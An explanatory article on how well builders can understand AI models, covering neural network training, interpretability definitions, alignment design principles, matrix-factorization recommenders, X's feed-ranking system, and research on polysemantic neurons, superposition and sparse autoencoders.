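# Programmer understandability as a design constraint for advanced AI

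## What programmers know about a model they have trained

Programmer understandability is how well the people who build an AI system can understand what goes on inside it. As a design constraint, it means that the builders leave out any component, internal representation or learning step they cannot follow, even if including it would make the system more capable. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Programmers could meet the constraint fairly easily if they wrote AI systems line by line, but for most current systems they write a training procedure that produces a machine-learning model.

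### How training works

Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) reduces this procedure to 200 lines of Python code. The script trains a tiny language model on about 32,000 first names, after which the model can generate new name-like strings such as "karai" and "vialan". The model is a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts 4,192 numbers in the model, called weights or parameters, which start out random.

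In each round of training, the script picks one name and feeds it through the model letter by letter. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each of 27 symbols (the 26 letters, plus a marker for the start and end of a name). The script then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the symbol that actually comes next. The loss is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. For every weight, the script computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

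Karpathy illustrates the gradient with a formula of two numbers, *L* = *ab* + *a*. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, *L* is 8. Raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by about 0.004, so the gradient for *a* is 4, and the gradient for *b* is 2. Subtracting one hundredth of each gradient from its number gives *a* = 1.96 and *b* = 2.98, and *L* falls to about 7.80. Training a model repeats this step, with a few refinements and many more numbers. In microgpt, 1,000 rounds reduce the loss from about 3.3, equivalent to an even guess among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, equivalent to an even guess among about 11. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but Karpathy maintains that everything they add to the basic algorithm is for efficiency.

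### What is missing

Suppose someone wrote a name generator by hand instead of training one. One line might put a *u* after every *q*. Whoever wrote that line can explain it, and a colleague who dislikes the rule can delete the line.

Karpathy knows the structure of his model, microgpt, because he chose it. For example, he knows that 432 of its weights form a table with sixteen numbers for each of the 27 symbols. But nobody chose the seventh number in the row for *m*, and nobody can look up what it stands for. Its value is the result of a thousand rounds of small corrections during training. The same is true of full-scale models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result.

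Anyone with a copy of a model can print all its weights and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The computer scientist David Bau calls this an "embarrassment of data" in Mounk's interview with him, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. A neuroscientist may need five years to study a handful of a mouse's neurons, while Bau can look at billions of signals from an artificial network within minutes. His difficulty is finding out what information the signals contain and which of it the model uses. Because people can examine a model down to the last bit, Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, finds "black box" a puzzling name for it. He prefers "epistemic opacity", since what people lack is understanding.

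A programmer who has a model's weights can run it on any input to get the output, but each run shows only what the model does on that input. The programmer lacks a description in human terms, far shorter than the list of weights, that predicts what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. "It always puts *u* after *q*" is such a description. Someone who had read a few hundred of microgpt's names might propose this rule, and might be right, but no weight is labeled with it.

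### Three senses of a readable model

Some learned models come with a usable description, or nearly so. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished three possible meanings. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand its learning procedure well enough to prove, say, that the procedure will settle on a single solution.

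A short decision tree does well on the first two counts. It is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A tree three questions deep contains at most seven questions, and predicting for any one patient takes at most three of them. Researchers cap the depth to keep trees readable, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does in its model comparison.

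A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With thousands of inputs, nobody can hold the whole sum in mind, but each weight can still be understood as the amount the output changes when its input goes up by one unit. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on this interpretation. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Linear models do have the best-understood learning algorithm of the models discussed here, because mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution.

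A large ensemble combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. With 500 trees, each ten questions deep, a single prediction depends on the answers to 5,000 questions, out of as many as 511,500 in the ensemble. Each question is as clear as one in a short tree, but the combined vote has no short explanation.

It is hard to say what even the individual parts of a neural network do. Each of its units, called neurons, outputs one activation but may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. How common such neurons are is now debated. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought this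 result was important but well short of solving interpretability. Lipton points out that the learning algorithms for deep networks work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to work on the next problem.

| Model | Can a person simulate the whole? | Can a person name each part? | Do people understand the learning algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes, if the inputs have clear meanings | Largely |
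| Linear model with thousands of inputs | No | Yes, with care | Yes, with proofs |
| Large ensemble of trees | No | Each question, but not the combined vote | Partly |
| Neural network | No, unless it is tiny | Only in part, and after much work | No general guarantees |

The ranking depends on size as well as type. Lipton argues that a sufficiently large linear model, rule list or tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model can also be transparent in one of the three senses but not another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but a small experiment in *Interpretability in ML* makes this doubtful. The experiment used a tree three questions deep, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the brightness of 784 pixels. Anyone can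 follow the tree from top to bottom, yet it is unclear why training picked those pixels. A tree of the same size that used human-chosen properties, such as the number of corners in the digit, was easier to explain but much less accurate.

Most learned models are hard to understand by inspection, probably because the loss measures only error. Training therefore does not favour weights that a person could read over others that predict equally well. The exceptions are models whose form leaves little room for anything unreadable, such as a decision tree with seven questions about quantities that already have names.

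### Understandability as a design constraint

If a model's form determines how much of it people can read, builders can choose the form with that in mind. In an early argument for doing so, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to screen mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm never sees an applicant's race, but approvals of black applicants have been falling. Of ten applicants whom human judges rate as equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. A decision tree or a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) is, in their words, "much more transparent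 to programmer inspection". With one of these, an auditor might discover that the algorithm relies on addresses and penalises people who were born or used to live in poor neighbourhoods.

The remark reached the alignment field through *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The post quotes it in support of a common view that builders of safety-critical systems should put reliability ahead of capability and prefer transparent methods. The post also includes caveats that weaken the contrast. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be any clearer than a large neural network. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to read than a 200-node Bayesian network, but it is unclear whether this still holds with 100,000 of each. Some apparent transparency may also come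 from a good user interface rather than the underlying system. These reservations are serious because an advanced AI would presumably be large whatever its builders made it from.

According to *Understandability principle*, a GreaterWrong wiki entry last edited in March 2017, builders have a better chance of aligning an AI if they understand more of its inner workings. One design goal that follows from this principle is to give an AI explicitly represented preferences. The entry acknowledges that the principle is so broad that it may verge on an "applause light", a phrase that everyone approves of and that commits nobody to anything. The only objections it reports came from people who rejected one of two premises: that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, or that an AI whose goals miss part of what humans value could lose most of that value. The principle is too broad to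 show an engineer which parts of an AI to understand or how much capability to give up for that understanding.

Yudkowsky's effability principle is more demanding. According to *Effability principle*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, the chance of success rises with insight into the *deep structure* of an AI's cognition, meaning how the smaller pieces of its thinking fit together. The main example is separating what an agent wants from what it believes. If an agent reaches for a piece of cheese and finds it too high, it only has to change its belief about how to get cheese, and its desire for cheese can stay fixed. Someone who doesn't make this distinction may conclude that all of the agent's goals must be open to change for it to adapt. A chess program could likewise have a known, stable preference for winning while its beliefs about good moves become better than any human's.

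As Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe, the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they were justifiably confident that its moves would tend to lead to won positions. Programmers can reasonably ask for this kind of prediction about a system more capable than they are. A description of such a system in human terms has to cover what it is steering towards, because it cannot cover each step.

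The argument for effability also relies on the coherence theorems, a family of mathematical results. They imply that an agent whose strategy no other strategy clearly beats acts as if it had a consistent set of probabilities and a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. On this argument, a sufficiently advanced AI will end up with something like a utility function whether or not anyone writes one in, so it is wiser to write it in and know where it is. The argument is weak here because the theorems describe only behaviour, and an agent can satisfy them without any separate component that holds its preferences for a programmer to read. In a trained neural network, wants and beliefs may both be spread over the same weights. Arbital itself raises the practical worry that deep insights of this kind may have to come one after another, so that adding researchers would not speed the work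 up much.

The main rival to the understandability principle is the supervisability principle. According to its supporters, human behaviour is the only thing people already know to be aligned, so an AI's behaviour is the only thing they can train by direct comparison with a trusted standard. People have no such standard for the smaller parts inside the AI. Supporters therefore conclude that developers should focus on making the comparison of behaviour as accurate as possible. Both camps value understanding but disagree about what to make most understandable.

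In the mortgage case, a behavioural test with ten applicants exposed the discrimination without anyone looking inside the algorithm. But the test could not show the bank that addresses were the cause, or which other groups the algorithm treated in the same way. Testing behaviour works for the cases that somebody thinks to check, so the argument for looking inside gets stronger as a system meets more situations that nobody anticipated.

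### Explaining a model afterwards or building it to be read

Post-hoc interpretability methods try to explain a model after its builders have trained it without regard to readability. A model is interpretable by design if its builders restricted its form or training so that people can read its computation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches with a causal test. In a model that is interpretable by design, the readable components lie on the path from input to output, so changing one directly changes what the model does. Ordinary neurons also lie on that path, but people often cannot read them. Some post-hoc methods build a simplified imitation of the model, which is easy to read but does not lie on the path.

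Post-hoc methods don't reduce predictive performance, as Lipton notes in the published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, because they leave the model unchanged. But an imitation can match the model on most inputs and still compute its answers differently, so that its explanation is plausible but doesn't describe the computation that produced the output. Gao and colleagues call this the fidelity gap. Some post-hoc methods narrow the gap by altering the model's own components and observing the effect, though they produce many small findings that are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model. Designing a model to be interpretable avoids the gap, but a model restricted to concepts that people recognise may have to discard information that would have improved its answers. Some builders add a side channel that carries uninterpreted information past the readable part.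 This recovers performance, but the readable part then no longer accounts for everything the model does.

### Four questions about any claim to understand a model

Claims to understand a model vary widely, and it helps to ask the same four questions about each. The first is whether someone understood the whole model, one component, the reason for a single output, or only the algorithm that trained it.

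Héder argues that transparency depends on the knowledge of the person looking, and cites a draft engineering standard, IEEE P7001, that distinguishes users, the general public and experts such as auditors and accident investigators. An explanation that satisfies a music listener ("other users who listened to this also liked the following") is of little use to an investigator. The reader may now be another AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had worked out, from the raw weights alone, that another network had learned to play the video game Pong. The networks that Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison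 (2026) tried one of the team's examples on a much smaller model than Astra and found that it could also read weights. A programmer who gets an explanation from a model still has to check whether it is true.

Programmers can test an explanation of a model's behavior by using it to predict outputs on new inputs, or by changing the component thought to produce the behavior and checking whether the output changes as expected. These tests provide much stronger evidence than people agreeing that the explanation sounds sensible.

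Making a model understandable to its programmers may reduce its accuracy, require extra computing or months of expert labour, or delay its release. In 2013 MIRI held that, as a general rule, the most powerful methods were also among the least transparent. Gao and colleagues believe that newer designs can make the internal structure of large models readable while keeping the models competitive, but they also list reduced expressive power and harder training among the drawbacks of several such designs.

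## A recommender system whose factors have no fixed meaning

Matrix factorization predicts how much people will like things they have not tried, using ratings that they and others have already given. The model does little more than multiply pairs of numbers and add the results. It is far simpler than a neural network, but most of its numbers have no fixed meaning.

Matrix factorization became prominent through the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million one-to-five-star ratings by about 500,000 customers of over 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict about 3 million hidden ratings with at least 10% less error than its own system. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) described the approach that had put their team in the lead. In 2008, together with another team, they had cut the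 error by 9.46%. Their winning entries for the contest's yearly progress prizes combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of matrix factorization.

### How the model predicts a rating

Some recommender systems rely on people to describe each item. In the Music Genome Project, which the internet radio service Pandora uses, a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of named characteristics. Matrix factorization instead gives every film a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, called factors, and every user a list of the same length. Training determines all of these numbers without an analyst. With 100 factors, the Netflix data require about 52 million numbers.

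Koren and colleagues report that methods based only on past behaviour are generally more accurate than methods based on descriptions, except for new users and new products, which have no past behaviour to learn from. Insisting on named characteristics would therefore require a lot of expert labour and usually make recommendations somewhat less accurate.

The system predicts a rating by multiplying each number in the user's list by the number in the same position in the film's list and adding the products. This sum is the dot product of the two lists. If a user's list is (2, 1) and a film's list is (1, 3), the predicted rating is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

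Most versions also include a baseline that anyone can explain. Suppose the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a user named Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than other people. The baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The dot product then only has to predict how far Joe's tastes move his rating away from 3.9.

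Training works much as it does in Karpathy's microgpt. For each known rating *r*, the loss is

(*r* − *p*·*q*)² + λ(‖*p*‖² + ‖*q*‖²),

where *p* is the user's list, *q* is the film's list, *p*·*q* is their dot product and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *p*. The first term measures error. The second is a penalty on large numbers, with a strength λ that the programmers choose, and it keeps the model from fitting accidents in the few ratings that most users have given. Nothing in the loss refers to genre, mood or actors.

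People can still find meaning in the factors. Koren and colleagues plotted films by their first two factors and thought that anyone familiar with the films would see clear meanings. The first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to more serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second separated quirky independent films from formulaic ones like *Armageddon*. But the plot does not show that seriousness was learned in training and stored in the first position of every list.

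### Why the factors can rotate

Put the users' lists into a table *U*, with one row per user, and the films' lists into a table *V*, with one row per film. The table of all predictions is then *UV*ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Now take any invertible matrix *A*, which is a way of mixing and rescaling the factors that another matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Replace *U* with *UA*, and *V* with *V*(*A*⁻¹)ᵀ. The predictions become

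*UA*(*V*(*A*⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = *UAA*⁻¹*V*ᵀ = *UV*ᵀ.

The factors have changed, but every prediction is the same, so we cannot tell from the ratings which set of factors is right.

The size penalty removes some of this freedom. For example, doubling every user's first number and halving every film's first number turns the lists above into (4, 1) and (0.5, 3), which still score 5. But the squares in the two lists now add up to 26.25 instead of 15, so this pair incurs a larger penalty. A rotation, on the other hand, leaves the length of every list unchanged, so the penalty stays the same too. Here are the same user and film after two different rotations:

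| Rotation | User | Film | From factor one | From factor two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 45 degrees anticlockwise | (0.71, 2.12) | (−1.41, 2.83) | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| About 27 degrees clockwise | (2.24, 0) | (2.24, 2.24) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Factor one adds 2 to the score before any rotation, subtracts 1 after the first rotation and supplies the whole score after the second. If a programmer had looked at the original factors and explained that the user would like this film partly because of its seriousness, as measured by factor one, that explanation would only have reflected where the axes happened to lie. Two training runs that start from different random numbers can end in different rotations, so a label for factor one may not even apply to the next run of the same program.

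The descriptions by Koren and colleagues still hold, since the films at one end of their plot really are lowbrow comedies and horror films. Programmers can also fix the axes by convention. Singular value decomposition, a closely related technique, orders them by how much of the variation in the data each one accounts for. But the convention doesn't change the predictions. "Seriousness" names one direction that people picked out of infinitely many, all of which the model treats the same.

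Rotation also preserves the distances between films, so a programmer can rely on a finding that two films are close together if it takes all the factors into account. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together in the two-factor plot, but the third factor separates them.

### "Because you watched"

Recommender services often explain their suggestions with messages like "because you watched" a certain film. Such a message doesn't mention factors, so rotating them doesn't undermine it. Whether it is faithful depends on how the system made the prediction.

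Predictions are easiest to explain when they come from a neighbourhood method, an older alternative to matrix factorization. To predict a user's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, the system looks up that user's ratings of similar films, such as other war films or other Steven Spielberg films. An explanation that names those films lists the actual inputs to the prediction.

In a factor model, a user's past ratings affect a prediction through the user's list of factors. Suppose that the films' factors are already fixed and that a user has rated two films. Film A has factors (1, 0) and got a 4, and film B has factors (0, 1) and got a 2. With λ = 1, and with the penalty counted once, the best list (*x*, *y*) for this user is the one that minimises

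(4 − *x*)² + (2 − *y*)² + *x*² + *y*².

The answer is (2, 1), the list for the user in the example above. If the user had never rated film A, the list would be (0, 1), and the score for the new film, whose factors are (1, 3), would drop from 5 to 3. Without film B, it would drop to 2. Film A therefore accounts for 2 points and film B for 3, and these amounts stay the same under any rotation. A message that credits the two films is faithful, and a programmer can check it by deleting ratings and recomputing the score.

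A single film's influence is less clear when films overlap. Adding a film C with the same factors and rating as film A raises the score to about 5.67. Deleting either A or C then lowers it by only 0.67, while deleting both lowers it by 2.67. The message "Because you watched A" would then be a poor guide to what the system would have recommended if the user had skipped A. The message also omits other people's ratings, which largely determined where the films lie relative to each other.

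Watching a film is also weaker evidence of taste than rating it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that systems that passively track viewing have little evidence of what people dislike. A message of this kind can accurately describe the computation and still name a film the user hated.

### The ranking algorithm of X

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published more than other social networks about its recommender, the system that chooses posts for the default "For You" feed. The version it first released, on 31 March 2023, was built around a neural network called the heavy ranker, which estimated how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it and so on. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers had defined hundreds of its inputs by hand, such as whether the post contained images and how many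 followers its author had.

The system multiplied each estimated probability by a fixed number and added up the results. X calls these numbers weights, but we call them multipliers here because people set them, while training adjusts a model's weights. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75.

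The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assessed this release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. He considered the most important part to be the multipliers, which Twitter had to publish separately because it adjusted them too often to keep them in the code. Twitter withheld the trained models and the user data, whose release would have violated users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside Twitter could work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular user. Narayanan also thought that data matters much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

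In January 2026 X published a new system. Its ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. In the documentation, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix instead learns what is relevant from the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to or shared. X's stated reason for removing the hand-engineered features, which people could read, is that doing so makes the data pipelines and the serving of the model much less complex.

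The documentation describes how the system assembles a feed:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for posts from other accounts. For the search, one network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list, and the system picks the posts with the highest dot products. As in matrix factorization, rotating both sets of lists would change none of the results.
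2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.
3. Phoenix estimates the probability of 15 actions for each remaining post. They include liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.
4. The system computes Σ (multiplier × probability) over these actions. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative multipliers.
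5. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and picks the highest-scoring posts. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, says in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the 2023 system ranked posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares. Narayanan's account is more plausible, because the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. The larger change was to the network's inputs.

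John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that more and more decisions were moving into neural networks, where even X's own engineers can't understand them. An engineer who raises the multiplier for replies knows that posts likely to attract replies will rise in the feed, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a single weight inside Phoenix does.

The January release left out the multipliers, the trained model and the training data. X has since filled some of these gaps:

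| Release | Multipliers | Trained ranking model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes, separately from the code | No | No |
| January 2026 | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | A small version | No |
| August 2026 | Yes | Full training code, but not the weights in use | Synthetic data |

The small model that X (2026) added in May has two layers and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. The live system uses a larger model, according to X's documentation as quoted on the personal blog onyxdigital. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, reports that the August release included Phoenix's architecture but not its trained weights. It is the only source for that claim.

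### Why this post went to this user

The multipliers in the August release are readable but easy to misinterpret. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link and −234 for reporting it. Some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X clarified the next day that the system multiplies these numbers by the probability that a particular viewer will act, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, the like adds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the score. A report that is a thousand times less likely subtracts only about 0.009.

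In an announcement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it wanted the release to let people answer for themselves "why they see particular content". The published code allows only part of an answer. Someone with the live model and a user's history could print the probabilities for a post and find, say, that most of its score came from a high chance of a reply. That would accurately describe the final sum but wouldn't explain why Phoenix assigned a reply a high probability.

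A programmer inside X could investigate further by deleting some of the user's past likes, running Phoenix again and seeing whether the probability falls. Because Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates, the test doesn't have to recreate the rest of the feed. But a transformer can combine past actions in ways that don't reduce to a sum of separate contributions, so deleting them one at a time may miss the combinations that matter. People outside X can't run the test on the live model without its weights.

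ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X let outside researchers try the code before the August release, and that they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer themselves. This is good evidence that the code works, but a Phoenix trained on other data may rank posts quite differently from the one X uses. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised a more relevant check in July, in which outside reviewers would verify that the running system matches the published code. The published details can also go out of date quickly. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two more changes in October.

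X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets eligible users download a record of the labels X has attached to their account or posts that might limit who sees them. People defined and named these categories, so a user can understand a label such as "spam" without knowing anything about Phoenix. The decision to apply a label is harder to trace. Kumari explains in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers could use them to get around the rules.

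## A neuron that responds to cats and cars

Rotating the factors of a recommender changes none of its predictions, so there is no particular reason to expect any single factor to mean something. A neuron, by contrast, adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a simple function to the sum, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two neurons have sums of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Since the position of the axes affects what the network computes, researchers could reasonably hope that single neurons would represent single properties of the input.

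### The neuron in 2020

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues tried to understand InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, one part at a time. Some parts were easy to understand. For example, the incoming weights of one neuron showed that it detected cars by using detectors for windows near the top of an image patch and for wheels near the bottom.

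Neuron 4e:55, number 55 in the layer called 4e, was an exception. The photographs that activated it most strongly included cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers also generated images by adjusting pixels to maximize the neuron's activation, and these showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common, and this became the standard view. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons*, the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

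Polysemantic neurons threatened the project of reading networks part by part. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector clearly means that wheels count as evidence for a car. But if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the weight between them covers 25 possible relationships, and a programmer looking at it can't tell which of them it is there for.

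### How five features fit into two numbers

The leading explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons by overlapping. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input *x* is a list of features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to recover it:

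*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Training adjusts the matrix *W* and the list of offsets *b* to minimise the loss

Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature *i*. In one version, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes for general readers, the network had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

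Suppose a network stores five features in two numbers. Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and the five directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, so their dot product is −0.81. If only feature 1 is on, *W*ᵀ*Wx* is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, but the two neighbours still appear at 0.31 although they are off.

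A negative offset gets rid of them. If the directions are about 20% longer and every entry of *b* is −0.45, the network recovers any single feature perfectly, as long as the feature is either fully on or off. With two features on, it fails:

| Features that are on | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
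| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

Neighbours exaggerate each other. Features 1 and 3 wipe each other out, and feature 2, which is off, appears in their place. (These settings also shrink a feature at half strength from 0.5 to 0.28, so a trained network has to compromise.)

Whether such mistakes are worth it depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is independently active in 10% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs. A network that reserved its two numbers for two features and ignored the other three would miss at least one active feature in about 27%. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together in 81% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues found a corresponding pattern when they trained networks. When all five features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right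 angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first of the two stored numbers goes up when feature 1, 2 or 5 is active. Anyone who looked only at that number would see a unit that responds to three unrelated things, much as 4e:55 seemed to.

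But the toy network shows only that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that they can also arise because the features may not line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons store one feature each, with the two features at right angles. If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though there was room to give each feature its own neuron.

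### Untangling neurons with a second network

If superposition is the cause, the natural remedy is to look for the directions in which a model stores its features. Anthropic (2023) took this course after concluding that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. From a list of activations *a*, the autoencoder computes a much longer list *f*, in which each entry stands for one candidate feature, and then rebuilds *a* from *f*. A typical loss is

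‖*a* − *â*‖² + λΣ|*f*ᵢ|,

where *â* is the rebuilt list. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding. The second, whose strength is again λ, punishes the use of many features at once. Given the two stored numbers from the pentagon, an autoencoder with five entries could find the five original directions, because they let it describe most inputs with a single active entry.

Autoencoders also worked on InceptionV1, the model that started the discussion. *Zoom In* and its sequels had described families of neurons that detect curves at different angles, with some angles missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders trained on the model's early layers found more curve detectors that filled gaps, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

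The results on language models were more disappointing. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so an explanation in terms of its features leaves out whatever the model does with the remainder. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since one feature may split into several narrower ones when there are more entries. A general feature may also stop firing on cases that a narrower feature has absorbed, so a feature for words beginning with *a* could have unexplained exceptions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labeled "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A readable dictionary also doesn't prove that the model learned the features in it. Autoencoders can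 extract plausible features even from networks with random weights, possibly because the input data are already made up of sparse features.

The most damaging evidence came from practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using autoencoders to detect harmful requests to a language model. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labeled examples, worked almost perfectly even on kinds of prompts not in its training data. Probes built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on those prompts, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, autoencoders also lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a test of detecting concepts and steering models with them. A programmer who already knows what to look for has simpler and better tools. Autoencoders may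 still be useful for finding concepts that nobody expected, since a probe only finds what somebody has thought to label.

### The V shape

Cammarata now thinks the untangling was mostly unnecessary. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, first published on 15 October 2026 and revised on 30 October, he argues that he and his colleagues misread the original evidence. Zvi quotes the passage about 4e:55. Cammarata opened the familiar grid of cats and cars, spent a few seconds asking for the first time what one thing the images might share, and came up with a V shape.

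Several of this reading's predictions about other images hold up. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the list and reports that rounded shapes push the activation in the opposite direction. The label "cats or cars" doesn't explain the response to pool tables. The furry legs in the 2020 images are harder to see as a V, and a few well-chosen examples are weaker evidence than a prediction test on thousands of random images. Still, "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it fits cases that the old one got wrong.

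Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by different kinds of object. He suggests trying to describe such a neuron without using groups of nouns. This makes the neuron easier to understand, but its name becomes less informative. A reader can infer much less about how the model will label a photograph from "V shape" than from "cat" until someone has also worked out what later neurons do with the shape.

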